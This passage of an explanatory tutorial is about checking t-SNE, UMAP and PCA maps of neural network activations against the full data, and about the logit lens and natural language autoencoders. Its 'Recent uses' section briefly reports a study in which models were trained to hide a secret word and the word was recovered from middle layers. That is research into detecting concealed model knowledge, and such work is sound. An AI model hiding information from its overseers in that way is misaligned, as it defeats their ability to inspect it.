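Olah's map of a translation network is an example of how to use these maps properly. It groups sentences by their first word, which is easy to check without the map by counting how often a sentence and its nearest neighbours in the full space begin with the same word.

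## Checking a projection against the full data

An analyst who makes a projection still has the full vectors and can use them to check anything the projection appears to show. A sensible order is to start with scores that need only the projection and those vectors, then redo the projection several times, and finally run controls, one of which needs a new recording.

### Neighbours and distances

The quickest score is the share of neighbours that the map keeps. For each point, list its 10 nearest neighbours in the full space and its 10 nearest on the map, count how many are in both lists, and average over all points. With 1,001 points, a random arrangement of dots would keep 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Longer lists raise the chance level: with 500 neighbours it is 50%, so a score of 60% is poor. De Bodt and colleagues therefore rescale the score so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. If Q is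 the share kept, k the number of neighbours and n the number of points, the rescaled score is

R = ((n − 1)Q − k)/(n − 1 − k)

For 1,001 points, a share of 60% becomes 0.6 with 10 neighbours but only 0.2 with 500.

An average score can hide a region where points lose most of their neighbours. If 900 points keep half their neighbours and the other 101 keep none, the average is still 45%. Colouring each dot by its own score shows where the map is unreliable.

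The second score is the correlation between distances in the full space and distances on the map, over all pairs of points. It mostly reflects the large-scale layout, and a map can do well on one score and badly on the other. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets. Their review grew out of a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, and its 21 authors include McInnes, one of UMAP's developers. Each cell below gives the share of the 10 nearest neighbours kept, then the distance correlation:

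| Method | Mouse brain cells | Developing brain tissue | Human genomes | Wikipedia paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 2%, 0.92 | 2%, 0.88 | 4%, 0.83 | 0%, 0.32 |
| MDS | 4%, 0.88 | 4%, 0.89 | 4%, 0.70 | 0%, 0.63 |
| Laplacian eigenmaps | 11%, 0.25 | 7%, 0.73 | 4%, 0.30 | 1%, 0.18 |
| PHATE | 19%, 0.34 | 14%, 0.72 | 12%, 0.65 | 2%, 0.14 |
| t-SNE | 46%, 0.45 | 38%, 0.67 | 20%, 0.68 | 26%, 0.27 |
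| UMAP | 25%, 0.53 | 21%, 0.64 | 14%, 0.46 | 8%, 0.23 |

MDS (multidimensional scaling) is designed to preserve all distances. Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE start from a neighbour graph and are popular for data that vary continuously. On every data set, either PCA or MDS had the highest distance correlation, and t-SNE kept the most nearest neighbours but still lost more than half of them. A lost neighbour may still be close by, for example in eleventh place, so it's worth repeating the score with longer lists.

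The Wikipedia column comes closest to a plot of activations, because its data are 485,859 vectors of 768 numbers each that a language model produced from paragraphs of text. MDS plotted them as a fuzzy cloud because the distances between the full vectors were nearly equal. t-SNE and UMAP showed many clusters with recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics.

The map with the best neighbour score may not be the most useful one. For brain tissue that had developed over 120 days, t-SNE had the best score, but both t-SNE and UMAP split the development into clusters. Laplacian eigenmaps kept only 7% of the neighbours, yet its first axis followed the age of the tissue.

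For the two sets of brain data, de Bodt and colleagues first used PCA to reduce the vectors to 50 dimensions, which kept about 60% of the variance. They then measured every map against the reduced vectors, so the scores don't include what PCA lost. Anyone who reduces activations before mapping them can account for this loss by also computing the scores on the original vectors.

### Groups in the full space

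A map can exaggerate the gap between groups and still have a high distance correlation. In the earlier example, the full distances were 10.05 within groups and 10.20 between them. A map where those distances are 1 and 2 would have a correlation of exactly 1, because correlation ignores an added constant. The silhouette score is 0.5 on that map but 0.015 for the full vectors, so comparing the two scores reveals the exaggeration. A paper that reports a silhouette score should therefore give the score for the original space, or for both the original space and the map.

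Groups can have a low silhouette score even when they are not mixed. One example is a small disc of one class at the centre of a thin ring of another. If the ring has radius 1, a point on it is on average 1.27 from the other ring points but only about 1 from the disc, so its silhouette is (1 − 1.27)/1.27, or −0.21, even though the classes do not touch. A useful second measure is the share of each point's nearest neighbours in the full space that have the same label, which would be close to 100% here.

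You can also find the groups without projecting the data. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) joins every pair of activation vectors closer than some threshold and raises the threshold until all the points form one group. This simple use of topology records which groups merge and at what threshold. It would separate the disc from the ring, because each is connected and there is a gap between them. The method measures distances between the full vectors, using cosine distance by default. The software also draws a scatterplot, which uses PCA only to place the dots and outlines the groups found in the full space.

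Athreya and Rosen compare the groups with the labels using two numbers. Purity is the share of points whose label is the most common one in their group, and homogeneity is the share that belong to the main group for their label. They choose the threshold that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. In their main test, with 200 photographs in ten equal classes, putting every photograph in its own group gives a purity of 1 and a homogeneity of 10/200, so the score is 0.715. A layer's score is evidence of grouping only if it is higher than this.

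The network in that test was a vision transformer that classified 96% of test images correctly. At layer 9, the classes soon merged into a single group as the threshold rose, but at layer 11 they stayed separate for much longer. This result describes the full vectors, and a t-SNE map alone could not have supported it. However, the method can join two otherwise separate groups if a thin chain of intermediate points connects them. Athreya and Rosen repeated the analysis on ten samples of images, which was sensible with only 20 images per class.

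### Redrawing the map

The next step is to run the same method again with different random seeds. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP this way up to 1,000 times on each of 31 data sets. To compare two maps, they moved and rotated one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch. Some data sets gave almost the same map every time, but for others even the number of visible clusters changed between runs, so two analysts with identical settings could have reached different conclusions.

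Nylund and colleagues' remedy is to align all the maps and plot each point at its median position. They also tried drawing an ellipse around each point to show how far it moves between runs. The median maps scored about as well as single maps on most quality measures, but they didn't test whether readers draw better conclusions from the median maps.

Agreement between runs is weak evidence that a pattern is real. Nylund and colleagues also mapped points drawn from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters. The median of 1,000 UMAP runs was almost identical to a single run, and both had the same false patches of high and low density. Only the random seed changes between runs, so UMAP can reproduce the same accidents of the sample every time. Adding 1% or 5% random noise to the data before each run reduced the problem and had little effect on average quality. Leaving out part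 of the data is another way to vary it. For a language model, leaving out whole texts is better than leaving out single tokens, because tokens from the same text are correlated.

The settings need varying too. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) develops a way to judge them before the program places any dots, using two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a point's total neighbour weight that goes to points with its own label. Recall measures how well the points with one label are connected to each other; in its most lenient form, any path through points with that label counts as a connection.

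On three well-separated clusters of 50 points each, t-SNE at a perplexity of 2 had perfect precision but very low recall, and the map broke each cluster into fragments. At a perplexity of 5, precision and recall were both perfect. Precision fell to 0.92 at a perplexity of 80 and to 0.37 at 149, where most of the weight joined points from different clusters.

These numbers help trace a fault to its source. Van der Hoorn and colleagues mapped 19,029 brain fibres in eight classes with UMAP, and one class appeared to cut another in two. The divided class had very high recall, so the neighbour graph had not split it. A second run with the same settings showed the class in one piece, so the split had arisen when UMAP placed the dots.

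They also suggest choosing the perplexity that gives the best combination of precision and recall, which for the fibres was 606 instead of the usual default of 30. This helps to find out whether any setting can show the expected classes. But it uses the labels to pick the setting most likely to show those classes, so the map is not independent evidence that the network separates them.

Finally, the analyst should try a different projection method. If two clusters on a t-SNE map overlap on the first two principal components, they may still separate on the third or fourth. If they overlap on every component and the silhouette score is near zero, the gap between them is probably much smaller than it looks on the map.

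### Testing a particular gap

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, offer a more direct test of whether a gap in a t-SNE map is real. They keep all the existing dots in place and calculate where t-SNE would put one additional vector, then move that vector gradually through the full space and track its dot. In one example, they moved the vector in a straight line between the centres of two overlapping groups. The dot stayed with one group until the vector was 47% of the way along, and by 48% it had jumped to the other. The data had no gap at that point, so the gap in the map was produced by t-SNE.

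From this idea they derive a perturbation score for each dot, which measures how far the dot moves when its vector changes by a moderate amount. A second score, based on tiny changes, detects the small false clusters that appear when the perplexity is too low. Both scores rely on the assumption that changing one point hardly affects the rest of the map. Liu and colleagues checked this by deleting single points, which changed the map by about 4% to 7% with 1,000 points and 3% to 4% with 5,000. But the assumption can fail, as in the earlier example, where adding one point at the average of the data made both clusters disappear. Deleting a few points and redrawing the map shows whether the assumption holds for a given data set.

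For their main test on a neural network, Liu and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image classifier, already trained on ten classes of small photographs. They gave it test photographs from those classes and photographs of textures, which belonged to none of the classes. t-SNE placed some textures inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars. In these clusters, a randomly chosen texture had a higher perturbation score than a randomly chosen ordinary photograph about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is good enough to pick out dots for closer inspection but not to identify every misplaced one.

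When t-SNE tore a curled sheet of 1,000 points in two, the perturbation score was high exactly along the tear, while two older tests, EMBEDR and scDEED, marked most of the map as unreliable. Computing the score exactly takes 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 points. Shortcuts reduce the two days to about 40 minutes.

### Controls

De Bodt and colleagues point out that the best score a data set allows is usually unknown, so it is hard to tell when a map is good enough. Controls at least show what the score would be if the supposed structure were absent.

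| Control | What stays the same | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the network | Inputs, architecture and layer | Everything the network learned |
| Shuffled labels | Vectors and map | The link between vectors and labels |
| Random vectors with the same averages and covariances | Number of points, dimensions and, roughly, the explained variance | Clusters and curves |

Comparing against an untrained copy of the network matters most when the claim is about learning. Van der Maaten and Hinton's nearest-neighbour test showed, for instance, that handwritten digits are already partly grouped by their pixels, so clusters in a hidden layer may have little to do with training. Mapping the raw inputs as a further comparison takes little extra work.

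Shuffling the labels changes only the colours of a t-SNE or UMAP map, so the analyst has to compare the real and shuffled labels using a number, such as the silhouette score on the full vectors. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, the chance of such a result when the vectors are unrelated to the labels is about 1 in 1,000. When several vectors come from one text, the analyst should shuffle the labels between whole texts, because shuffling them between individual vectors makes the shuffled scores too low. An analyst who used the labels to choose an axis has to choose it again after every shuffle.

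Projecting random vectors with the same preprocessing and settings as the real ones shows what the method draws when the data has no clusters. If the random map has islands about as distinct as those in the real map, the real map's islands are not evidence of clusters.

A projection can easily beat chance and still lose most of the neighbours. PHATE kept only about 2% of them in the Wikipedia data, yet that is roughly 1,000 times the chance level because the dataset has so many points. The untrained network is usually a harder baseline to beat.

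### Drawing and reporting

De Bodt and colleagues recommend giving both axes the same scale, because stretching one distorts the distances. They also recommend showing the explained variance on PCA axes, but leaving tick marks off t-SNE and UMAP maps because the marks suggest that distances can be measured. Plotting the points in random order keeps one class from covering another. Colouring the points by details such as the date or source of each input can reveal groups unrelated to the label.

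The caption or methods section should give the software version, all settings, and, if the map is important to the argument, at least one quality score. It should also mention the other methods and settings the analyst tried. Further calculations, including clustering, should generally use the higher-dimensional vectors, because the map's distortions would affect the results. De Bodt and colleagues' most important rule is that a two- or three-dimensional map should not support definitive scientific statements. It can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs an independent test.

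Published work falls short of this. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers from visual analytics, a field whose researchers should know these methods well. t-SNE appeared in 75 papers and UMAP in 31. Of the 136 papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method, and almost none reported their settings.

Jeon and colleagues counted a use as unsuitable if the method did not preserve what the task required. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, and PCA and MDS suitable for judging distances, density and the separation of classes. By this standard, around half of the uses of PCA and MDS were unsuitable. UMAP had the highest rate of unsuitable uses, but t-SNE had the largest number because it was the most popular.

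These rates depend on a rough classification. Jeon and colleagues judged whether each paper's method suited its task, not whether its conclusion was wrong. They consider t-SNE and UMAP good for finding outliers, largely because of a user study, but Bergam and colleagues found that both methods can hide outliers among ordinary points. The texture photographs are another example of this.

The interviews with 12 researchers who used these methods help to explain the habits. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a clear or attractive picture, and four of them did not understand what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise anything else. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on projection methods, five of whom blamed the fact that t-SNE and UMAP have well-maintained software, while alternatives are harder to find and run. Adjusting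 settings until the classes separate is a particular problem for plots of neural networks, because the plot is often supposed to test whether they separate.

### Two published claims

In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) trained a network with 24 hidden units to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. He then pruned it by setting the smallest 95% of its weights to zero, which left each hidden unit with an average of about 39 of its 784 inputs. t-SNE maps of the hidden layer showed two clear clusters before and after pruning. Kumar calls this "strong visual evidence" that the pruned network preserves the geometric structure of the original.

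The maps support a weaker conclusion, that most images in both networks have near neighbours of the same class. Two similar maps don't show that the geometry is similar, because t-SNE can produce the same picture from data with very different separations. The maps also can't show that a flat boundary still separates the classes, which is Kumar's other inference. The network's performance is better evidence for that, because the output unit applies a flat boundary to the hidden layer and its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by only about 0.01.

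One could test the claim about geometry without a map by comparing each image's ten nearest neighbours in the original hidden layer with its ten nearest in the pruned one, then correlating the two sets of distances. Repeating the comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the agreement comes from the images themselves.

Kazemian and colleagues support a more specific claim about their small transformers with other kinds of evidence. In a cellular automaton, a cell's next state depends on a few nearby cells, whose tokens may be far apart in the sequence. Their theory is that the first layer gathers these cells' states and the second looks for earlier places where the same pattern occurred. For the simplest automata, attention in the first layer should fall on four particular cells of the previous time step, and in a trained model it did. Probes at each layer also agreed with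 the theory.

Compared with such evidence, a t-SNE map can only be an illustration. Four cells with two states each can form 16 patterns, so the vectors after the first layer might fall into as many as 16 groups. Those groups appearing on a map would fit the theory, but the map would look the same if the second layer didn't use the patterns. Reporting every t-SNE setting would let others redraw the map, but it wouldn't show whether the second layer uses them.

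## Following the same inputs across layers and training steps

To see how a network rearranges its inputs, analysts often make one picture per layer or training step and look for dots that have moved. This works only if the pictures share a frame of reference, which separately made pictures do not.

### Why separate pictures do not line up

PCA chooses new axes every time it runs. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the points for cats can move from the left of one plot to the right of the next even though the activations haven't changed. The horizontal and vertical axes can also swap, for example if two directions have variances of 4.1 and 4.0 in one layer and 4.0 and 4.1 in the next. An axis may even change meaning, for example if the first component separates texts by subject at layer 5 and by punctuation at layer 6.

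Neighbour-based maps are harder still to compare. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, trained small image classifiers for 99 epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded their outputs throughout. The MNIST classifier began to settle at epoch 30, but t-SNE and UMAP still produced quite different maps for epochs 30, 31 and 32. The network didn't learn to recognise 1s until epoch 14 or 7s until epoch 21, but these changes were hard to see in the maps because all the dots moved a lot from one epoch to the next.

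Before choosing a remedy, the analyst needs to know whether the coordinates of the full vectors correspond:

| Comparison | Do the coordinates correspond? | Simplest common frame |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at successive training steps | Largely, since each unit's weights change gradually | One fixed linear projection |
| A transformer's residual stream at different depths | Largely, since every block adds to the same vector | One PCA basis for all blocks |
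| Ordinary layers with different units | No | A rotation fitted to the data or taken from the weights |
| Two separately trained networks | No | A rotation fitted to the data |

### One PCA basis for all layers

For a residual stream, the analyst can pool the vectors from all blocks, run PCA once and plot every block on the same two axes. If a dot stays still from one block to the next, its vector has not changed along those axes, though it may have changed along others.

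The pooled axes tend to capture variation from the layers that vary most. Suppose block 2 varies along one direction with a variance of 4, block 20 varies along a perpendicular direction with a variance of 100, and the two have the same average vector. With equal numbers of vectors, the pooled variances are 2 and 50. The first axis is then block 20's direction, and all of block 2's dots land on a single point along it. Reporting explained variance separately for each layer would reveal this, because the axis keeps 100% of block 20's variance and none of block 2's.

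Comparing training steps raises a similar difficulty. If the analyst fits the axes to vectors from the last step and uses them to plot earlier steps, the early vectors may look shapeless only because they vary along other directions. The analyst can easily check this by fitting the axes to the first step and repeating the plot.

### Rotating one layer onto another

When the coordinates don't correspond, the analyst can look for the rotation that brings one set of vectors closest to the other. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Let X and Y be tables of centred activation vectors from two layers, with one row per input, the same inputs in the same order, and the same number of columns. (If one layer is narrower, columns of zeros can fill the gap.) The task is to find the matrix Q that minimises

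‖XQ − Y‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of all squared entries and Q may only rotate or reflect. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the overlap between XQ and Y, so the best Q is the one with the largest overlap. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection:

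XᵀY = USVᵀ, and then Q = UVᵀ

For example, let X have the rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), and let Y be the same points after a quarter turn, with rows (0, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −2) and (1, 0). Then XᵀY has the rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), and its stretch factors are 8 and 2. Keeping the rotations and dropping the stretches gives Q with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which sends (2, 0) to its matching point in Y, (0, 2). The remaining mismatch is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(8 + 2) = 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, so the two layers' points would coincide if XQ and Y were plotted on the same axes.

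A rotation in a wide layer can fit noise, just as a probe can. If X and Y each hold 200 unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the best rotation leaves a mismatch of only about 2% of either set's total squared length. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so one set of 200 has almost the same shape as any other. The analyst should fit Q on some inputs and measure the mismatch on the rest. For the random vectors, that mismatch would be about 200%.

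Even when two layers' activations match perfectly, the network can also process them differently. For example, rotating (1, 1) by 180 degrees gives (−1, −1), but a ReLU leaves the first vector unchanged and turns the second into (0, 0).

### The Grand Tour

PCA works poorly on a classifier's final layer. The layer's softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and with ten equally common classes the ten outputs have similar variances. As Li and colleagues point out, the first two components are therefore hardly better than the third. They used the Grand Tour, which Daniel Asimov published in 1985. It multiplies every vector by a rotation matrix, plots two coordinates of the result, changes the rotation slightly and draws the next frame. Given enough time, the animation comes close to every possible two-dimensional view of the data.

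The analyst can also keep the view fixed while the data change. In one fixed view of the softmax layer, the 1s move to their own corner at epoch 14 and the 7s to theirs at epoch 21. The program treats training and test images the same way, so the analyst can compare the two. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, most training images settled in the correct corner while the test images kept oscillating, a sign of overfitting.

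Each class has a handle on the screen, the point where an input would land if the network gave that class a probability of 100%. An input split evenly between two classes lands halfway between their handles. The user can drag the handles to suit a particular question. In a set of clothing photographs, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots formed a triangle with a nearly empty middle, so the network mostly split its probability between two of them at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled their triangle, a sign that it confused all three. This reading holds only if no other class has its handle in the middle, since inputs assigned to that class would land there too.

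To carry a view from one layer to the next, Li and colleagues use the SVD of the weights, so they have no rotation to fit. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by the weight matrix A to give y = xA, and A = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the stretch factors. If R is the current view, the program draws the two layers as

before: xUR

after: yVR = xUΣR

The two pictures differ only by the stretch Σ. For example, if the weights negate every activation, all the dots stay where they are. If both layers used the same handles, every dot would move through the centre to the opposite side, even though a half turn of the view would undo the change. Any remaining movement comes from stretching, the bias or the nonlinear function.

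With the layers aligned this way, Li and colleagues traced the separation of shoes from other clothing back to layer 5. They also altered 89 images of the digit 8 until the network classified them as 0s. In the softmax layer, the altered images lay among the genuine 0s, but in the logits, one step earlier, they lay near the boundary between the two classes, on a separate plane. This difference would not be visible in a plot of the final layer alone, because softmax maps quite different logits to points near the same corner.

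The method was built for networks in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, and it needs further work to handle branches. For image layers, Li and colleagues had to write out a very large weight matrix in full.

### Joint maps, bands and neighbour lists

Neighbour-based maps can share a frame if one program lays them all out together. Dynamic t-SNE adds a penalty for movement to the usual loss:

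total loss = sum of the t-SNE losses at all steps + λ × sum of each dot's squared movement between successive steps

With λ = 0 the maps are independent, and with a very large λ the dots hardly move even if the data do. The analyst's choice of λ therefore partly determines how much movement appears, so the caption should give its value. M-PHATE maps units instead of inputs and joins the training steps into a single graph.

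Another solution is to draw groups and leave out the individual positions. *LatentFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for networks that predict molecular properties. It clusters the molecules separately at every layer and epoch, draws each cluster as a rectangle, and joins the rectangles with bands whose width shows how many molecules pass from one cluster to another. Layers run along one side of the chart and epochs along the other, so a reader can follow changes across both. The system also draws scatterplots, using either one PCA basis throughout or jointly arranged t-SNE and UMAP maps.

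In one case study, a chemist examined a network trained to predict how well molecules dissolve in water. At epoch 0, the clusters in the plot separated molecules built on rings from those built on chains. By epoch 19 the two kinds were fully mixed, but colouring the dots by solubility showed a smooth gradient across the plot. A second study compared two networks with the same architecture, one of which had trained on several three-dimensional shapes of each molecule. The two networks grouped the molecules similarly in the first three output blocks and differently from the fourth onwards.

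The same chemist had helped design the system over five months, so the studies don't show whether other users would find such patterns. Bands also depend on where the clustering method draws its boundaries. A molecule near a boundary can change clusters after moving very little, and a cluster that moves a long way can still appear as one unbroken band.

Each input's nearest neighbours in the two layers can be compared without aligning the layers, because rotating a layer doesn't change which vectors are close together. Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) built *Emblaze*, a tool that animates a scatterplot from one set of vectors to another and marks the dots whose neighbours in the full space change most. They first interviewed nine researchers who work with embeddings. Several distrusted the clusters in projections, and looking up nearest neighbours in the full space was among their most common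 methods.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B in one frame

Ning and colleagues applied many of these choices to two language models, using the 131,072 token positions per model described earlier. To compare layers, they scaled all vectors to unit length and fitted a single PCA to the whole set, leaving out the first token. They then plotted averages over texts or over positions. In both models the dots progress clearly from early layers to late ones. Before scaling, the vector lengths rise gradually with depth and jump in the last block.

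We would expect a running total to progress in an orderly way, and even a random walk traces a smooth curve under PCA. The plot is therefore weak evidence about whether the layers carry out distinct stages of processing.

More surprisingly, Ning and colleagues found that in the middle blocks, the outputs that attention and MLPs add to the residual stream occupied different regions of the plot, with or without scaling to unit length. They defined the middle blocks as 2 to 8 for GPT-2 and 6 to 27 for LLaMA, counting from 0. They believe that nobody had documented this separation before.

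The PCA plots show averages over texts, and averaging makes groups look more distinct. The UMAP maps show individual vectors, but UMAP can exaggerate gaps. The separation appears in both, which makes it more credible that the outputs differ, though Ning and colleagues give no silhouette score for the full vectors and no plot of an untrained model. The separation also doesn't show what the components do, because the plot could look the same if each kind of component added its own constant vector to every token.

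#### Position in the text

GPT-2 learns one vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token's embedding. To isolate position, Ning and colleagues averaged activations over texts and middle layers, reduced the result to six principal components and plotted all 15 pairs. The positions trace a helix, and a regular pattern appears in every pair. PCA produces an arch from almost any smooth series, but a helix has more structure because two of its coordinates are waves of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, as in (cos t, sin t, t). Earlier researchers also found the helix in the position vectors themselves, which is stronger evidence than a plot of later layers.

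LLaMA has no such vectors and instead uses RoPE, which rotates vectors inside each attention head by an angle that depends on position. Plots of LLaMA show a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud, and the pattern fades after the first few components. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether RoPE was responsible. The tail could also arise because attention averages over more and more preceding tokens, so each new one changes the result less.

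They tested this second idea by giving LLaMA a start token followed by the letter "e" repeated to the end of the text. As they had predicted, the vectors converged. They stayed fairly short for about 100 tokens, then grew almost as long as the first token's vector, and the late vectors pointed in a similar direction to it. Position can therefore affect the vectors even when every token is the same, but this result may not explain the pattern in ordinary books because the input was so unusual.

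#### Repeated UMAP runs

A reviewer asked whether the UMAP plots were stable, so Ning and colleagues repeated them. Attention and MLP outputs separated every time. GPT-2's plots hardly changed, but some of LLaMA's contained a few distant outliers that squeezed the other points into a small area. Outliers compressed the plot moderately in two of the six runs they show and severely in one.

Vector length did not explain the outliers. UMAP was using cosine distance, which ignores length, and no vectors were close enough to zero for their direction to be nearly arbitrary. The shortest had a length of 0.87, and the median was 5.73. In one run, Ning and colleagues searched the first 15 texts and found outliers in two. One text had a single outlier among 90,068 vectors, the output of an MLP at a full stop in a recipe. The other had 137, all from the attention layer of block 19 and nearly all at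 a vertical bar used for formatting. The recipe outlier and one of the vertical-bar outliers were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.08, yet UMAP drew them practically on top of each other.

Fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 produced extreme outliers nearly every time, and a day of adjusting the settings did not fix this. Ning and colleagues suggest that a few unusual vectors cause the outliers whenever the random sample includes one. Having 40 such vectors among the 5.8 million, for example, would be consistent with this explanation, since a sample of 100,000 would miss them all about half the time, but a sample of 500,000 would miss them all only 3% of the time.

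#### Which GPT-2?

The paper and the blog version by Ning and colleagues both describe the model inconsistently. They call it GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but number its blocks from 0 to 11, while GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks. NVIDIA's documentation page *GPT-2* also gives 774 million as the size of the large version, so the name and the parameter count are consistent. Twelve blocks is the default in Hugging Face's GPT-2 configuration and matches the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters.

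The smallest model seems more likely, because the plots of vector length include a jump in the last block and a drop after the final normalisation, so the recording apparently covered the whole network. The code that Ning and colleagues published includes the model name, which should settle the question and is worth checking before repeating the work. The model's size affects the interpretation, since blocks 2 to 8 are the middle of a 12-block model but lie in the first quarter of a 36-block one.

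### The logit lens: reading a layer as a prediction

All these frames use axes that the analyst has to interpret. A language model also has a built-in way to turn a vector into words, which it normally applies only after the last block. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it earlier. The analyst takes the residual stream vector h after some block, applies the model's final normalisation and multiplies by its output matrix W, which holds one row of weights per token:

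logits = W × norm(h)

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. These are the probabilities the model would predict at that position if the remaining blocks added nothing.

The usual plot is a heat map with one column per token position and one row per layer. Each cell gives the most likely next token, and its colour shows the probability. The entries below are invented, for a 12-block model and the prompt "The capital of France is":

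| After block | The | capital | of | France | is | Rank of "Paris" in the "is" column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | same, 1% | ist, 6% | course, 4% | France, 9% | not, 3% | 9,100 |
| 6 | first, 1% | city, 12% | the, 10% | French, 8% | located, 7% | 38 |
| 9 | first, 2% | of, 41% | the, 18% | comma, 16% | Paris, 29% | 1 |
| 12 | first, 2% | of, 52% | the, 22% | is, 20% | Paris, 58% | 1 |

Each cell is a guess about the token that follows the one at the head of its column. Under "capital", the early guess "ist" would complete "capitalist", but the final guess "of" is correct. Under "of", the guess "the" is wrong because the prompt continues with "France". Under "is", "Paris" first becomes the top guess somewhere between blocks 6 and 9. The last column shows that it had already risen a long way in rank by block 6, which the top guesses alone don't show.

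The bottom row must equal the model's ordinary output. If it doesn't, the code has an error, such as normalising a final hidden state that the library has already normalised.

#### Where the lens fails

In this heat map, "Paris" appears after block 6, but the model may have retrieved it earlier. The answer may already be present at another position, such as "France", or in a form that the output matrix doesn't map to "Paris". Suppose the output weights are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome", and an early layer holds (0, 3) whenever the answer will be "Paris". A later block adds (3, −3), which turns the vector into (3, 0). If we ignore normalisation, the lens gives "Rome" a probability of 95% at the early layer, although the vector there reliably indicates "Paris".

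The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to correct such differences. For each layer it learns a matrix M and a constant vector c, and computes

logits = W × norm(Mh + c)

The language model stays fixed while training adjusts M and c to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the example, training could make M swap the two coordinates, and the lens would then decode the early layer as "Paris". Belrose and colleagues found that the plain lens worked badly on several model families. In BLOOM, an open multilingual model, it often returned the input token instead of a plausible next one.

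Because the tuned lens is a trained probe, its correction can add information that the model hasn't computed yet. If an early vector identifies only the country, M might learn to map France to Paris and Italy to Rome, and the heat map would then show the capital before the model had retrieved it. Comparing the two lenses helps because if the plain lens already gives "Paris", M can't have supplied the answer.

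Both lenses are also limited to expressing a vector as a list of single tokens, so a long name appears only as its first piece, and an idea with no token of its own may not appear at all. Massive activations can also distort the first column, because they make up most of the vector's length and the normalisation divides the other entries by that length.

#### Recent uses

The logit lens remains popular because it needs no training and takes only a few lines of code. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained language models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, then recovered the word from the middle layers using several methods, including the logit lens. Because the researchers knew the word, the experiment also tested the lens. It worked for single-word secrets, which suit a method that returns single tokens.

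In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) name the logit lens, its tuned variants and sparse autoencoders as the existing ways to interpret activations without labelled examples. They object that all these methods can express a vector only as a weighted mixture of items from a fixed list.

### Putting an activation into sentences

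Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary prose. One language model writes a description of an activation vector, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a closer match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this method with sparse autoencoders, saying that English takes the place of a learned dictionary of vectors.

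The rebuilt vectors captured 60–80% of the variance, up from 30–40% before this training, when the two models had learned only from summaries of the preceding text. Many descriptions contain false details. For example, the description of a passage about a royal dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

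Researchers can also count these descriptions and plot them by token position. In five conversations, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in a foreign language to an English prompt, and that language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote a word of it. In a separate test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and altered related words. They then took the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions and added it to the model's activation, which changed the rhyme in a poem about half the time.

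*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal more than a direct question does. Qwen3-8B, an open model, had to identify attributes such as the native language of a person writing in English. It did better when given descriptions of four to eight activations than when given the text, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. But the describing model may have inferred some of these attributes itself, so a correct description doesn't prove that the original model would have used the information.

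### The information plane

The information plane is a plot that shows each layer as a single dot, which moves as training proceeds. The horizontal axis shows the mutual information between the layer's activations and the input, and the vertical axis shows the same quantity for the activations and the correct label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby popularized the plot in 2017 using small tanh networks. At first the dots moved up and to the right as the layers gained information about both the input and the label. Then, in a longer phase, they drifted left as the estimated information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression, attributed it to the randomness of training, and thought it explained why networks do well on new data.

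Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that the leftward drift depends on the activation function. It appeared with tanh, which flattens out at both ends, but generally not with ReLU. A single unit is enough to show why. Take four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, multiply them by a weight, and sort the unit's outputs into intervals 1/15 wide, which is the width of 30 intervals between −1 and 1:

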